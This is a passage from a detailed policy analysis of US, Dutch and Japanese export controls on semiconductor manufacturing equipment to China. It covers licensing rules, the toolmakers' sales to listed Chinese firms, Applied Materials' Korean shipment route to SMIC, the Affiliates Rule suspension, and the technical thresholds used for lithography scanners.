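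The footnote 5 rule is named after a note that BIS puts beside some Entity List entries. It covers most other chipmaking tools, including node-agnostic ones, and some of their parts. It applies if a firm with that note is a party to the deal, or if the goods will go into equipment that the firm makes, buys or orders. BIS added 140 organisations to the Entity List at the same time, and gave the footnote to nine of them and to seven existing entries, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024).

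A foreign-made tool can come under either rule in three ways:

- Its maker developed or built it directly from certain controlled technology or software.
- It comes from a plant whose main equipment is itself a product of American technology.
- It contains something, such as a chip, that comes from a plant of that kind.

Nearly every modern tool qualifies because of the chips inside it.

Without an exemption, ASML and Tokyo Electron would therefore have needed US licences for much of what they sell to China's leading fabs. BIS justified exempting the 33 countries on the grounds that they have the legal authority to control the key tools themselves and belong to multilateral export control bodies such as Wassenaar. It also cited American foreign policy interests.

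Toolmakers in the 33 listed countries are exempt from the equipment rule whether or not their governments use their authority to control exports. If one of those countries dropped its controls, its toolmakers would keep the exemption until BIS changed the list. BIS exempts exporters in other countries only if their government has equivalent controls in force.

Under the footnote 5 rule, whether a sale needs a licence also depends on who owns the seller and where the tool ships from. The table covers sales to fabs with a footnote 5 designation. The middle column refers to BIS's list of node-agnostic chokepoint tools, which BIS treats more strictly.

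| Seller and place of shipment | US licence for tools on the node-agnostic list? | US licence for other tools under the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch or Japanese firm, from home | No | No |
| Dutch or Japanese firm, from Malaysia | Yes | No |
| American firm's plant in Malaysia | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese-owned firm, from the Netherlands or Japan | Yes | No |
| Local firm in a close partner country outside the 33 | Yes, unless that country has equivalent controls | No |

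A Japanese toolmaker with plants in both countries thus has a reason to ship tools on that list from Japan rather than Malaysia.

The exemption can also weaken the controls on suppliers that still need a licence, including American ones. Unless a firm's Entity List entry says otherwise, BIS reviews a licence application case by case when a foreign tool exempt from the requirement does the same job. If Tokyo Electron can legally supply a comparable machine, for example, Lam Research has a better argument for a licence.

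Under the BIS rule, a tool already in China can be moved within the country without a licence unless its end use or end user changes. After the deadline, a fab could therefore still install tools it had stored in a warehouse, provided it was the intended user when they were exported. BIS amended and clarified parts of the rule a few weeks later (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

### The three regimes side by side

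The table gives the position on 5 December 2026.

| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools restricted country-wide | Over three dozen types that only advanced chips need, for China, Macau and other arms-embargoed countries | EUV scanners, most immersion scanners, and certain deposition, cleaning, inspection and overlay tools, for any country outside the EU | The 23 types from 2023 and ten entries added in 2025, for any country, with simpler procedures for 42 |
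| Tools restricted to certain fabs | All tools under US jurisdiction, for fabs that make advanced chips and for firms on the Entity List | No general rule, though officials can refuse a listed tool because of the buyer | No general rule for advanced fabs, but a licence for unlisted goods likely to end up in conventional weapons |
| Servicing | Limits on American people, parts and technology that support advanced fabs | Licence for software and technology needed to use tools on the national list, but no general ban | No general ban |
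| Components | Licence for parts for restricted tools and fabs, and for parts that help China build its own tools | Licence for specially designed parts of listed tools | Licence for parts and accessories of listed tools |

The country-wide lists have converged most. The Dutch and Japanese additions of 2025 came into force within six months of the American rule of December 2024, and parts of the two are nearly identical. Both governments restrict machines that use any of the same four light or electron-beam technologies to inspect patterned 300 mm wafers for defects of 21 nm or smaller. They also restrict overlay tools of the same accuracy and the same kind of atomic layer deposition (ALD) machine for molybdenum and ruthenium. The Dutch text is in Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025), and the Japanese one is in a summary by the Ministry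 of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI).

Japan's 2025 entries also cover certain annealers, etchers and implanters that the Dutch national list leaves out. Japan also broadened its definition of a restricted etcher to include machines with slower gas valves and fewer separately heated zones. Some differences look accidental. For one kind of deposition tool, for example, Japan restricts machines that use two or more metal compounds, while the Dutch order covers only those that use more than two.

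The Netherlands and Japan now also restrict upgrades, requiring a licence to export equipment that would raise a listed scanner's hourly output by even 1%. Without this rule, Chinese chipmakers that couldn't buy more scanners could still increase output from the ones they have.

The lists differ more on maintenance. The Dutch order restricts software and technology needed to develop, make or use the older immersion scanners. Dutch firms could previously maintain less advanced DUV machines without a licence, according to the trade publication Computable. They still service scanners in China, and one aim of the American MATCH Act is to end that. Japan's general entry on technology for chipmaking equipment covers only designing and making the equipment.

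American restrictions reach further because they apply to people as well as goods. In 2023, however, BIS eased the rules on people so that Americans could keep working for companies based in closely allied countries.

### Older immersion scanners

The Dutch government requires a licence to export older immersion scanners but does not ban such exports. When it introduced the requirement in September 2024, it said that it would judge each application separately and that "this is not an export ban" (Government of the Netherlands, *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, 2024).

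China imported roughly 90 immersion scanners a year in 2024 and 2025, nearly two-thirds of ASML's exports of such machines, according to ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*. The licence requirement was in force throughout 2025. Adding 90 machines a year to a fleet of about 340 would expand it by roughly a quarter in a year.

Some of those machines may not have needed a licence. The Dutch list covers machines with a same-machine overlay of up to 2.4 nm, and ASML rates the NXT:1965Ci at 2.5 nm, so that model appears to fall just outside it. A total for all models doesn't show whether Dutch officials approved most applications or Chinese fabs mostly bought machines that didn't need a licence.

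It's also hard to tell how officials treat different buyers. CSIS pointed out in 2023 that the Netherlands could change its licence review policy without publishing the change. Officials may be refusing scanners for SMIC's most advanced fabs and approving them for memory makers and 28 nm fabs, which would fit the import figures. If so, the control depends on each scanner staying where its licence says.

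The United States cannot easily stop sales of ASML's immersion scanners to China under its present rules. Its equipment rule covers these scanners but exempts shipments from the Netherlands, including ASML's. The Dutch government could restrict the sales without new legislation by refusing more licences or lowering the threshold for inclusion on its control list.

### Ordinary tools for advanced fabs

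Chinese fabs that make advanced chips can still buy many less advanced Dutch and Japanese tools. The American end-use control depends on what the fab makes, but the Dutch and Japanese lists only describe machines. A Japanese company can generally sell an etcher that falls below Japan's thresholds to a 7 nm fab on the same terms as to a fab that makes chips for home appliances.

Controls that cover only the most precise etching and deposition machines leave a larger opening than it may seem, because much of the extra etching and deposition in multi-patterning doesn't need that precision. A fab therefore has fewer machines to replace.

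The allies' published rules don't take into account how advanced each Chinese plant is, although CSIS had expected the allies to follow the American approach and do so. In its 2023 rule, BIS recorded a complaint that no ally had told its citizens that helping China make advanced chips could in itself support weapons of mass destruction. That legal theory is the basis for the American restriction on people, which BIS narrowed in response to the complaint.

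The closest Japanese equivalent is a reform that took effect in October 2025. Exporters must now apply for a licence to sell unlisted goods if they judge that the goods are likely to be used to develop or make conventional weapons. METI gave machine tools, chips and drone parts as examples, and admitted that exporters find it increasingly hard to check how buyers will use them. A toolmaker selling to a fab whose customers are phone companies could reasonably conclude that the rule doesn't apply. The rule would be more useful if METI told exporters which fabs to treat as a concern.

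One practical argument for the allied approach is that a customs officer can check a machine against a technical description, while finding out what a Chinese fab makes takes intelligence that the Dutch and Japanese governments may not have. But an ally that wanted to control sales by buyer could start with the fabs and firms BIS has already named on the Entity List.

### What changed in 2026

Neither gap appears to have closed this year. The Dutch list does not seem to have changed since November 2025, when an EU regulation moved the best immersion scanners, some deposition tools and the protective films for EUV masks from the Dutch list to one that binds every member state. The older scanners stayed under Dutch national control. The order says the move left the scope of the controls essentially unchanged. It added controls on two products that no Dutch company was known to make or export.

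Japan revised its control list again on 14 February 2026. The changes METI listed concern items such as programmable chips, oscilloscopes and submarine motors, and none affects chipmaking tools.

The Dutch government has also made clear that it doesn't want to go further under American pressure. It prefers targeted, case-by-case licensing to blanket restrictions, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). On 26 November the foreign trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the restrictions in the American bill go "far, far too far" and could leave ASML unable to do any business in China, according to Quell's *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026).

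## How allied equipment reached restricted Chinese firms

Because the Dutch and Japanese rules restrict machines rather than buyers, a Chinese firm on an American blacklist can still buy a great deal from ASML and Tokyo Electron. Outsiders had little idea how much such firms were buying until October 2025, when the House Select Committee on the CCP published sales figures it had collected from all five toolmakers. Those figures and several US enforcement cases show that foreign machines reached firms the US government wanted to keep them from through routes that were mostly legal.

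### What the committee counted

The committee wrote to the five companies in November 2024. Three months later, its Republican chairman and senior Democrat publicly criticised Lam Research for missing agreed deadlines (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Select Committee on China Calls Out Lam Research*, 2025). The committee later wrote that all five had cooperated.

The figures cover each company's financial years from 2022 to 2024 and the first few months of 2025. The companies supplied them, and the House committee took them as accurate. It converted all euro and yen amounts at fixed rates and did not adjust for the companies' different financial years, so small differences between companies or years mean little.

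The committee calls a firm restricted if it is on the Entity List or either of the two milder US lists, or is a known affiliate of such a firm. It counted sales to these firms in two ways:

- Sales to firms that were already on a list when they bought.
- Sales to firms that were on a list by February 2025, even if they bought before Washington listed them.

If a fab bought a machine in June 2024 and was added to the Entity List that December, only the broader count includes the sale. For American toolmakers, the broader count is about ten times as large as the narrower one.

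The committee did not investigate whether any company had broken export control law, and it says its findings do not imply that any did. Each toolmaker told the committee that it complied with the rules or had adequate procedures for doing so.

### Sales by buyer and year

Chinese fabs spent $38 billion with the five companies in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. Some toolmakers told the House committee that customers elsewhere had cut their spending in 2023, which freed capacity to fill Chinese orders outstanding since 2021 and 2022. State-owned companies accounted for 69% of the 2024 total.

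ASML's sales changed most visibly. The table shows the Chinese share of the lithography machines it sold, counted in units.

| Type of machine | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry DUV and older | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography | 29% | 44% | 59% |

China's share by revenue was only 36% in 2024, because ASML can't sell its most expensive machines, EUV scanners, there. Revenue share is the better guide to how much ASML would lose from a ban, but unit share better indicates how many wafers Chinese fabs can expose.

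Part of this equipment went to firms that Washington had already listed.

| Seller | 2024 sales to firms already on a list |
|---|---|
| ASML | $2.98 billion |
| Tokyo Electron | $1.23 billion |
| Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA together | $0.79 billion |
| Total | $5.0 billion |

Between 2022 and 2024, ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their sales to such firms. The committee says that the three American companies' sales fell by 56% over the same period, from 3.4% of their worldwide revenue to 1.5%. But in a footnote it says they grew by 16% over two years. These statements can't both be right, so the 2024 amounts are safer to use than the American trend.

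American controls have handed some business to foreign rivals, as the committee concludes, but the figures overstate how much. No American company makes scanners, so most of ASML's $2.98 billion did not replace sales an American firm could have made. Tokyo Electron competes directly with Applied and Lam, but even if all its sales to listed firms had replaced American ones, the total would be $1.23 billion. The lists also grew. Washington put the NAND maker YMTC on the Entity List in December 2022, so its purchases, previously ordinary trade, counted as sales to a restricted firm from 2023.

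The American and foreign companies look much more alike on the broader count, which includes customers listed after they bought. Firms on a list by February 2025 accounted for 20% of Lam and KLA's combined worldwide revenue in 2024, and 19% of ASML and Tokyo Electron's. Firms already on a list when they bought accounted for 2% and 9%, respectively. The American companies made most of their sales to these customers before the customers were listed.

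### Company reports since 2024

No one has published a breakdown by buyer for later years. In the first months of 2025, ASML and Tokyo Electron sold less to listed firms than in 2024 but more than in 2022. The House committee couldn't tell whether the drop from 2024 reflected a pause, orders delayed until later in the year or a lasting change.

ASML's total sales to China held up longer than it had predicted. In July 2025 the company expected China to provide around 25% of that year's revenue, but the actual share was 33%, according to Caixin Global's *ASML expects China revenue drop following backlog fueled surge* (2026). In its annual report, ASML says that its Chinese DUV business was stronger than expected and offset weak demand for mainstream chips elsewhere.

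China's share has since fallen to 23% of ASML's equipment sales in the third quarter of 2026, when the company sold 45 immersion scanners worldwide, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, expects about 20% for the whole year. Sales to China may not have fallen, because ASML's total revenue is growing quickly, so the table estimates the amounts. The 2026 estimate assumes that servicing and upgrades bring in the same proportion of revenue as in the third quarter.

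| Year | ASML's worldwide machine sales | China's share | Machine sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | €21.8 billion | 41% | €8.9 billion |
| 2025 | €24.5 billion | 33% | €8.1 billion |
| 2026 (forecast) | about €32 billion | about 20% | about €6.4 billion |

The 2024 and 2025 shares come from ICT Business' *ASML Expects Orders to Surge in 2026*. If the forecast is right, Chinese fabs will have spent a little over a quarter less on ASML's machines in 2026 than in 2024, even though their share will have halved.

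ASML doesn't expect the decline to continue. Dassen told analysts in October that demand from Chinese makers of mainstream logic and memory chips was strong and would probably stay strong in 2027 and beyond, according to Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is ‘Pretty Low’* (2026).

China's share of Applied Materials' sales also fluctuated, rising from 25% to 35% in a single quarter of 2025, according to TrendForce's *Latest U.S. Export Curbs on Chinese Blacklisted Subsidiaries Could Cost Applied Materials* (2025). One quarter's sales are therefore weak evidence of whether a control has worked.

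### Lawful sales of unrestricted tools

Most of the equipment reached Chinese fabs through ordinary sales that needed no licence, and some of the buyers were restricted only later. Between 2016 and 2020, SMIC bought 180 tools from Applied Materials for about $1.4 billion, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*. Most of them needed no licence. The United States added SMIC to the Entity List at the end of 2020, but many of those machines are still running in its fabs.

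Buyers also switched to tools that the rules still allowed. After the Netherlands began requiring licences for ASML's best immersion scanners in 2023, Chinese orders for the NXT:2050i and 2100i fell to zero. Orders for the slightly less precise NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. US rules restricted that model only for certain advanced fabs, and Chinese firms said they were buying it to make older generations of chips. But SMIC can also use it to make 7 nm chips. The House committee suspects that some may end up on advanced lines, but it doesn't document a case.

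Listing one company in a group also left the others free to buy. The DRAM maker CXMT was among the 30 largest Chinese customers of four of the five toolmakers. CXMT is on the Defense Department's list of military companies, one of the two milder lists. All five sold to Changxin Jidian, a Beijing memory company in the same parent group that was on no list. The American end-use control can still cover both companies, but sellers have to work out which factories make advanced DRAM.

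### Huawei's network of new fabs

Huawei designs chips but has few openly declared fabs of its own. US lawmakers and several news organisations say Huawei directs a group of formally independent companies, some of them new, that buy equipment and make chips on its behalf. The table gives the House committee's findings on four of these companies.

| Company | Link to Huawei's network that the committee cites | On the Entity List since | Large customer of |
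|---|---|---|---|
| PXW | Same owner as SwaySure and PST; near the network's other fabs | December 2022 | ASML and Tokyo Electron |
| SwaySure | Owner also controls the toolmaker SiCarrier | December 2024 | All five toolmakers |
| PST | Owner also controls SiCarrier | December 2024 | All five toolmakers |
| SiEn | Serious talks about a direct Huawei investment | December 2024 | All five toolmakers |

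PXW, SwaySure, PST and SiCarrier all belong to an investment company of the Shenzhen city government. Washington listed PXW in 2022 but did not list its sister companies for another two years. During that time, SwaySure and PST became major customers of every toolmaker, while PXW was a major customer only of the two foreign ones. This suggests that a listing restrains American sellers but is easy to get around if the same owner can open another fab under another name.

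In October 2024 the committee's leaders named SwaySure, PST and SiEn in a letter to the Commerce Department, which listed all three within two months. Four of the toolmakers had already ended their financial years by then, so the three firms made almost all of their purchases up to 2024 before they were on any list.

Lam Research's figures show how quickly sales could move. Firms that were already on a list provided 29% of its Chinese revenue in 2023 but 7% in 2024. Firms that were on a list by February 2025 provided 39% and 59%. Subtracting one from the other gives the share that came from firms Washington had not yet listed:

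| Lam's Chinese revenue | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| From firms already on a list | 29% | 7% |
| From firms that went on a list later, by February 2025 | 10% | 52% |
| From all other customers | 61% | 41% |

Sales to firms that were later put on a list rose from roughly $0.4 billion to $3.3 billion. The committee thinks Lam may have redirected sales from listed companies to new ones that had taken over their role, but it based this view on sales totals, not on evidence about particular orders.

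Part of the jump may have a more ordinary explanation. The Defense Department added CXMT to its list in January 2025, so any purchases CXMT made from Lam before then would count as sales to a firm that was listed later. CXMT is an established DRAM maker that was expanding rapidly, not a replacement for a blacklisted fab. Without figures for each customer, outsiders can't separate CXMT's orders from those of the Huawei-linked fabs. New fabs also place most of their orders while they are being fitted out, which would have produced a surge whatever Lam intended.

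Huawei's control over these companies is less certain than their ownership. The committee relies on corporate records, press investigations and satellite images of new plants, but its footnotes also cite posts on a Chinese question-and-answer site. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed the companies, which is some corroboration. Even if Huawei gives no orders, the companies' shared ownership with SiCarrier matters because a fab with a full set of foreign machines gives a Chinese toolmaker somewhere to test its own machines against them.

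### Licences for SMIC

Companies on the Entity List can also buy equipment with permission. When BIS listed SMIC in 2020, it said it would judge most applications case by case. The House committee obtained two toolmakers' records of their applications to supply SMIC or its affiliates from January 2021.

| Outcome | First toolmaker, to December 2024 | Second toolmaker, to September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
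| Approved | 110 | 39 |
| Denied | 22 | 5 |
| Returned without a decision | 32 | 13 |
| Still pending | 32 | 9 |
| Total | 196 | 66 |

BIS approved 56% of the first company's applications and 59% of the second's. Of the applications it decided, it approved 83% and 89%, respectively. These approval rates don't show how much equipment SMIC received, because one application can cover several SMIC companies and the records don't identify the machines the licences covered.

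The committee thinks the approved machines were very likely not advanced and may have been for making chips at older nodes. That fits the mild policy in SMIC's entry, but the policy also let BIS approve tools usable at both older and advanced nodes without knowing which chips they would eventually make.

In 2023 and 2024 ASML applied several times for US licences to send items to two of the newer fabs, SwaySure and SiEn, and to its own repair subsidiaries in China. BIS had not decided any of these applications when the committee examined the data. The delay affected only goods under US jurisdiction, and most of ASML's exports leave from the Netherlands, which is exempt from the American rule on foreign-made tools.

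### Shipment through a foreign subsidiary

In February 2026, Applied Materials agreed to pay $252.5 million for sending ion implanters to SMIC through South Korea without licences. Its admissions and the internal emails quoted in the Bureau of Industry and Security's order describe this route in more detail than any other.

Applied built the main parts of its implanters in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and usually shipped them straight to customers. In spring 2020 its trade compliance staff began planning for the possibility that Washington would restrict sales to SMIC. On 25 September 2020, BIS sent Applied a letter requiring a licence for those sales. The next day a manager told employees that "we need to go into hyper drive on [South] Korea". Under the new process, which the company called "dual-build":

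1. SMIC placed an order, and workers in Gloucester partly built the machine.
2. Applied shipped the unfinished sections to its Korean subsidiary, together with nearly all the parts needed to complete them.
3. Staff there, some of them from a local contractor, finished and tested the machine. They left some sections untouched in storage.
4. The subsidiary sent the machine to SMIC, where installers added an outer enclosure and a wafer-handling unit from Singapore, as they always had.

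Applied used this process only for SMIC and kept supplying every other customer directly from Gloucester. It delivered parts of 54 implanters, worth $118 million, between March 2021 and June 2022, and attempted two more shipments worth $3.9 million each.

Applied's compliance staff had concluded that the work done in Korea made the machines foreign. They used the substantial transformation test, relying heavily on the number of labour hours spent in Korea. Customs law uses that test to decide where a product comes from, but the export regulations do not include it. Applied's computer system automatically blocked shipments to SMIC, but employees overrode the block whenever a machine met the conditions on their checklist.

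BIS instead applied the rule that an item of US origin stays under US export law wherever it goes, and a machine doesn't become foreign because workers abroad finish assembling it from American shipments. Had Applied made the machines in Korea largely from parts that didn't come from the United States, BIS would have had to determine how much controlled American content they contained. In most cases, foreign-made goods fall outside US rules if that content is no more than 25% of their value. A foreign factory that stayed within that limit could thus have supplied SMIC lawfully at the time. The December 2024 rule on foreign-made tools has since narrowed that option for the most advanced machines and for Chinese fabs that BIS has marked for stricter treatment.

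Applied had a strong commercial incentive to get round the licence requirement. It had applied for licences in late 2020 and was still waiting months later. Losing SMIC's implanter orders would have cost it $112–150 million a year, and losing all of SMIC's business more than $1 billion. Managers feared that rivals would take the orders for good. SMIC pressed Applied to ship the machines quickly because they were holding up the expansion of one of its Beijing fabs. SMIC had reason to exaggerate its need, but the episode supports the view that implanters are hard for a Chinese fab to replace at short notice, though Applied's managers worried that foreign competitors might be able to supply them.

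The penalty was exactly twice the value of the 56 completed and attempted shipments, or about 1% of Applied's revenue in its 2022 financial year. The company must also audit its Chinese exports twice, and BIS can bar it from exporting for three years if it fails to pay or to complete the audits. The settlement came more than three and a half years after the last delivery and did not address the implanters that SMIC had already received.

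### Intermediaries

A fab on the Entity List can also have another company buy equipment for it. On 12 September 2025 the Commerce Department added two Chinese firms, GMC Semiconductor Technology and Jicun Semiconductor Technology, to the list for acquiring American chipmaking equipment for two SMIC companies in Beijing, according to Reuters' *US tech clampdown widens to 32 firms across Asia and Middle East* (2025). Both SMIC companies were already listed, and officials would probably have refused a licence to supply them directly.

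Reuters did not report the number of machines, their value, or whether the original sellers knew where the equipment was going. Their knowledge matters legally because an unlisted Chinese trading company could buy many tools without a licence. Listing GMC and Jicun makes it harder for them to act as intermediaries again, but it doesn't recover the equipment or stop SMIC from using a new intermediary.

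Toolmakers' own records contain almost no evidence of this route, because a sale to an unlisted firm that passes the machine on to SMIC appears in their accounts as an ordinary sale. It would appear the same way in the figures that the House committee collected.

### The disputed EUV machine

The most serious allegation, and the least supported, is that an EUV scanner reached China. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML executives in a series of meetings in June 2026 that Washington believed one could be operating there. ASML denied it. TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (2026) reports that the officials offered no proof and that ASML accounted for its machines in a document listing 314 in use and 26 out of service, with none in China.

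An EUV scanner weighs about 180 tonnes and is the size of a school bus, so it would be hard to move without the supplier noticing. But the count of machines comes from ASML itself, and it doesn't rule out that parts from a dismantled machine reached China. The Commerce Department had not said whether it had any evidence, according to Verdict's *ASML asserts compliance with China export controls on EUV machines*. The article also cites a December 2025 Reuters report of a Chinese EUV prototype built under the direction of former ASML engineers. That prototype could explain a suspicion that someone in China was running an EUV scanner, even if no ASML machine had left its owner, but no official has said so.

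### The Affiliates Rule and its suspension

In September 2025, BIS tried to use the Affiliates Rule to extend the restrictions on listed companies to some of their unlisted affiliates. Applied Materials, for example, had continued to supply SMIC affiliates that Washington hadn't listed.

The rule's 50% threshold counts stakes held through other companies and adds together the stakes of different listed firms. A company in which one listed firm holds 30% and another holds 20% therefore falls under the rule, as the National Law Review explains. Because the test is based on ownership rather than control, a listed firm that holds 49% of a fab and appoints its managers would not automatically bring the fab under the rule, although the seller would have a reason to look more closely.

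The Affiliates Rule extends restrictions from a parent to its subsidiaries, but not from one sister company to another. This matters for Huawei's network because SwaySure and PST share an owner with PXW, a listed company, but PXW doesn't own them. Unless the listed firms hold undisclosed stakes in SwaySure and PST, the rule would not have stopped sales to either company before December 2024. The House committee similarly says that Chinese companies can cooperate to evade controls without any formal corporate link.

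The rule would still have affected a lot of trade. TrendForce reported that Applied Materials estimated it would lose $110 million in the last quarter of its 2025 financial year and about $600 million in the following year. The $600 million is more than three-quarters of what all three American toolmakers sold in 2024 to firms that were already on a list. It covers all of Applied's affected customers, and the company didn't say how much came from subsidiaries of SMIC or other chipmakers.

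The Affiliates Rule applied for only six weeks, from 29 September to 9 November 2025, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS issues one year suspension of Affiliates Rule expansion*. The United States then suspended it for a year as part of its trade truce with China, and in November 2026 BIS extended the suspension to match the truce. BIS did not change the rule, which will take effect again after 10 January 2027 unless BIS acts further, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026).

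The rule is still suspended as of 5 December 2026, and lawyers differ on how much exporters must check in the meantime. Squire Patton Boggs wrote that BIS had suspended all the rule's changes to the regulations, but Crowell & Moring advises that exporters must still investigate a customer's ownership. The cautious course is to check, especially as a machine ordered now may not be ready to ship until after 10 January.

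The suspension makes the rule a bargaining tool in trade talks, which weakens it even if it returns. A listed company that expects restrictions on its subsidiaries to come and go with those talks has a strong incentive to buy equipment through the subsidiaries while it can.

### The Hua Hong letters

In April 2026, the Commerce Department sent letters to at least a handful of American equipment companies, telling them to halt certain shipments to two plants of the chipmaker Hua Hong, according to *US Halts Chip Tool Shipments to China's Hua Hong* (2026), a Reuters story published by Newsmax. Lam, Applied and KLA were believed to be among the recipients. BIS sent Applied the same kind of letter in September 2020. Such letters take effect at once and bind only the companies that receive them.

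One plant, Fab 6 in Shanghai, belongs to Hua Hong's subsidiary Huali, whose website describes it as a 28/22 nm fab. Huali began developing 7 nm chips there in 2025 with help from SiCarrier. The other, Fab 8a, doesn't appear on the website, and Reuters' sources believed it was still under construction. The sources also said Huawei planned to move part of its AI chip production from SMIC to Hua Hong.

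Fab 6 shows the weakness of rules that depend on what a factory makes. American toolmakers could lawfully equip it for 28 nm production, and Huali had no reason to tell them when it began preparing for 7 nm. BIS's letters removed any doubt for the companies that received them, but their only effect on the machines already installed was to make American parts and support harder to obtain.

One of Reuters' sources said American suppliers could lose billions of dollars in sales, particularly if a plant is new or being refitted. Hua Hong might replace some of the machines with Chinese or other foreign ones. McGuire called the letters a welcome first step but said they would work only if they covered shipments from the American companies' foreign subsidiaries. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies noted that neither Hua Hong nor Huali was under trade sanctions at the time, so the rule on foreign-made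 tools for marked Entity List firms did not cover them. A machine that an American company actually made in Malaysia or Singapore could therefore fall outside the controls unless BIS had written the letters to include it. Applied's response to its 2020 letter makes this a reasonable concern.

### How much of the flow was lawful

The table breaks down by buyer status the $38 billion that Chinese customers spent with the five toolmakers in 2024. The middle row is an estimate based on the committee's percentages for ASML, Tokyo Electron and Lam.

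| Buyer | 2024 sales | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Already on a US list | $5 billion | 13% |
| Went on a US list later, by February 2025 | at least $8 billion | at least 21% |
| On no US list by then, or not separately reported | up to $25 billion | up to 66% |

ASML and Tokyo Electron made $4.2 billion of the $5 billion in sales to listed firms, mostly from countries whose laws allowed those sales. The three American companies' $786 million could include sales under licence, sales to firms on the two milder lists, and sales of foreign-made tools outside US jurisdiction. Before they were listed, firms that Washington added later could buy ordinary tools like any other Chinese customer, unless the seller knew the fab made advanced chips.

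Applied's deliveries to SMIC, worth $118 million, are the only toolmaker case with a published value. They were spread over more than a year and equal about half a percent of what Chinese fabs spent with the five companies in 2022 alone. They were more important to SMIC than their value suggests, because it was waiting for implanters to expand a fab.

The estimate of the unlawful share is a minimum, because the committee didn't look for violations, and purchases by intermediaries look like lawful sales in a toolmaker's accounts. The estimate also omits any machines that Chinese owners moved from an older fab to an advanced one without a licence. But even if such hidden transfers in 2024 were worth 30 times as much as Applied's deliveries, they would have been less than a tenth of what Chinese fabs spent with the five companies that year.

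## Where to draw the line between permitted and banned tools

Most of the machines reached Chinese fabs lawfully, so better enforcement alone can't stop such sales. Governments have to decide which tools to control and whether to restrict sales to particular firms or to the whole country. They can define a controlled tool by its measured performance, its class (such as immersion scanners), the wafer size it handles, or the buyer's stated use.

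### The legal test for a scanner

US law already defines scanners by performance. Under the October 2023 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the control list includes every scanner that uses light with a wavelength below 193 nm, such as an EUV machine. A scanner that uses longer wavelengths has to meet two conditions before the control applies. One is a "minimum resolvable feature" of 45 nm or less, calculated as

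minimum resolvable feature = *λ* × K / NA

This is the usual formula for half-pitch, with K fixed at its physical limit of 0.25. The other condition is a limit on same-machine overlay, which the rule calls "dedicated chuck overlay". BIS set two bands, one for overlay of up to 1.50 nm and another for overlay above 1.50 nm and up to 2.4 nm.

Fixing K stops sellers from arguing that a machine isn't covered because their customers run it less aggressively. If officials had set K at 0.35, an immersion scanner would have a calculated resolution of 50 nm and fall outside the control.

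At a K of 0.25, a scanner with 193 nm light needs an NA of at least 1.07 to reach 45 nm. Even a perfect dry scanner, with an NA of 1, could reach only 48 nm, so the resolution condition works as a test for immersion.

The table applies the test, using ASML's overlay figures.

| Scanner | Calculated resolution | Same-machine overlay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NXT:2000i | 35.7 nm | 1.4 nm | In the stricter band |
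| NXT:1980i | 35.7 nm | 1.6 nm | In the milder band |
| NXT:1965Ci | 35.7 nm | 2.5 nm | Outside both bands |
| Best dry scanner (NA 0.93) | 51.9 nm | Irrelevant | Fails on resolution |

US country-wide controls cover the 2000i, but the 1980i falls outside the stricter band by 0.1 nm. The House Select Committee on the CCP says the 1980i is on the node-agnostic list, so US rules restrict it only for certain fabs. That list consists of entries 3B993 and 3B994 in the regulations, which sellers have had to follow since 31 December 2024 under a rule the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) issued that month.

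The effect of a technical limit can also depend heavily on the conditions attached to it. In the milder band, BIS claimed jurisdiction over foreign-made machines only if they were going to be used for advanced chips and the exporting country didn't control them itself. Chinese buyers who said they wanted the 1980i for older chips could therefore keep ordering it. When BIS announced the band, however, Pan and Cao's *How the latest US chip export controls exposed China's weak link* reported that ASML would face restrictions on shipping the 1980Di to China. It quoted an analyst at the research firm Counterpoint, who said losing the machine would have a "huge" impact on both advanced and mature chips.

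### How buyers can get round an overlay limit

A scanner's resolution depends on its light and lens, which are hard to change after delivery. Its overlay depends largely on sensors, software and how the fab runs it, so a limit on overlay is much easier to get around. A fab can buy a machine just too imprecise for the control to apply and improve it later. ASML's upgrade for the 1970Ci shows that this is possible.

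Export controls on upgrades can slow the reconfiguration of DUV machines for multi-patterning. According to AEI, the December 2024 rule restricted licences for software that does this, but Chinese engineers have reportedly kept developing their own tools to do it.

A fab can also improve its results without upgrading anything. ChinaTalk describes three methods, all of them routine:

- Send each wafer through fewer combinations of machines, so that the errors match from layer to layer.
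- Measure more wafers and more points on each.
- Strip and reprint any layer that comes out badly, using corrections based on its measured error.

Fabs use these methods sparingly because they are slow and expensive. Reprinting 30% of layers, for example, takes 30% more scanners. But China has scanners to spare. Even if SMIC makes 60,000 advanced wafers a month, reprinting 30% of layers would take up only seven or eight more scanners.

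AEI proposes setting limits according to what a machine could do after refurbishment, based on its aperture, overlay, wavelength and immersion capability. It says these limits would replace rules based on the chips a buyer claims to make, although US and Dutch rules have used resolution and overlay since 2023. AEI also says its approach would leave some immersion scanners unrestricted, but this would be difficult because all of ASML's immersion models have the same resolution and engineers can upgrade the older ones. A limit that fully accounted for upgrades would ban nearly all immersion scanners.

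One of AEI's examples is a scanner designed for 28 nm chips that SMIC has been testing for 7 nm production. But the scanner appears to be Chinese-made, so no export control would stop it.

### Naming a class of machine or a wafer size

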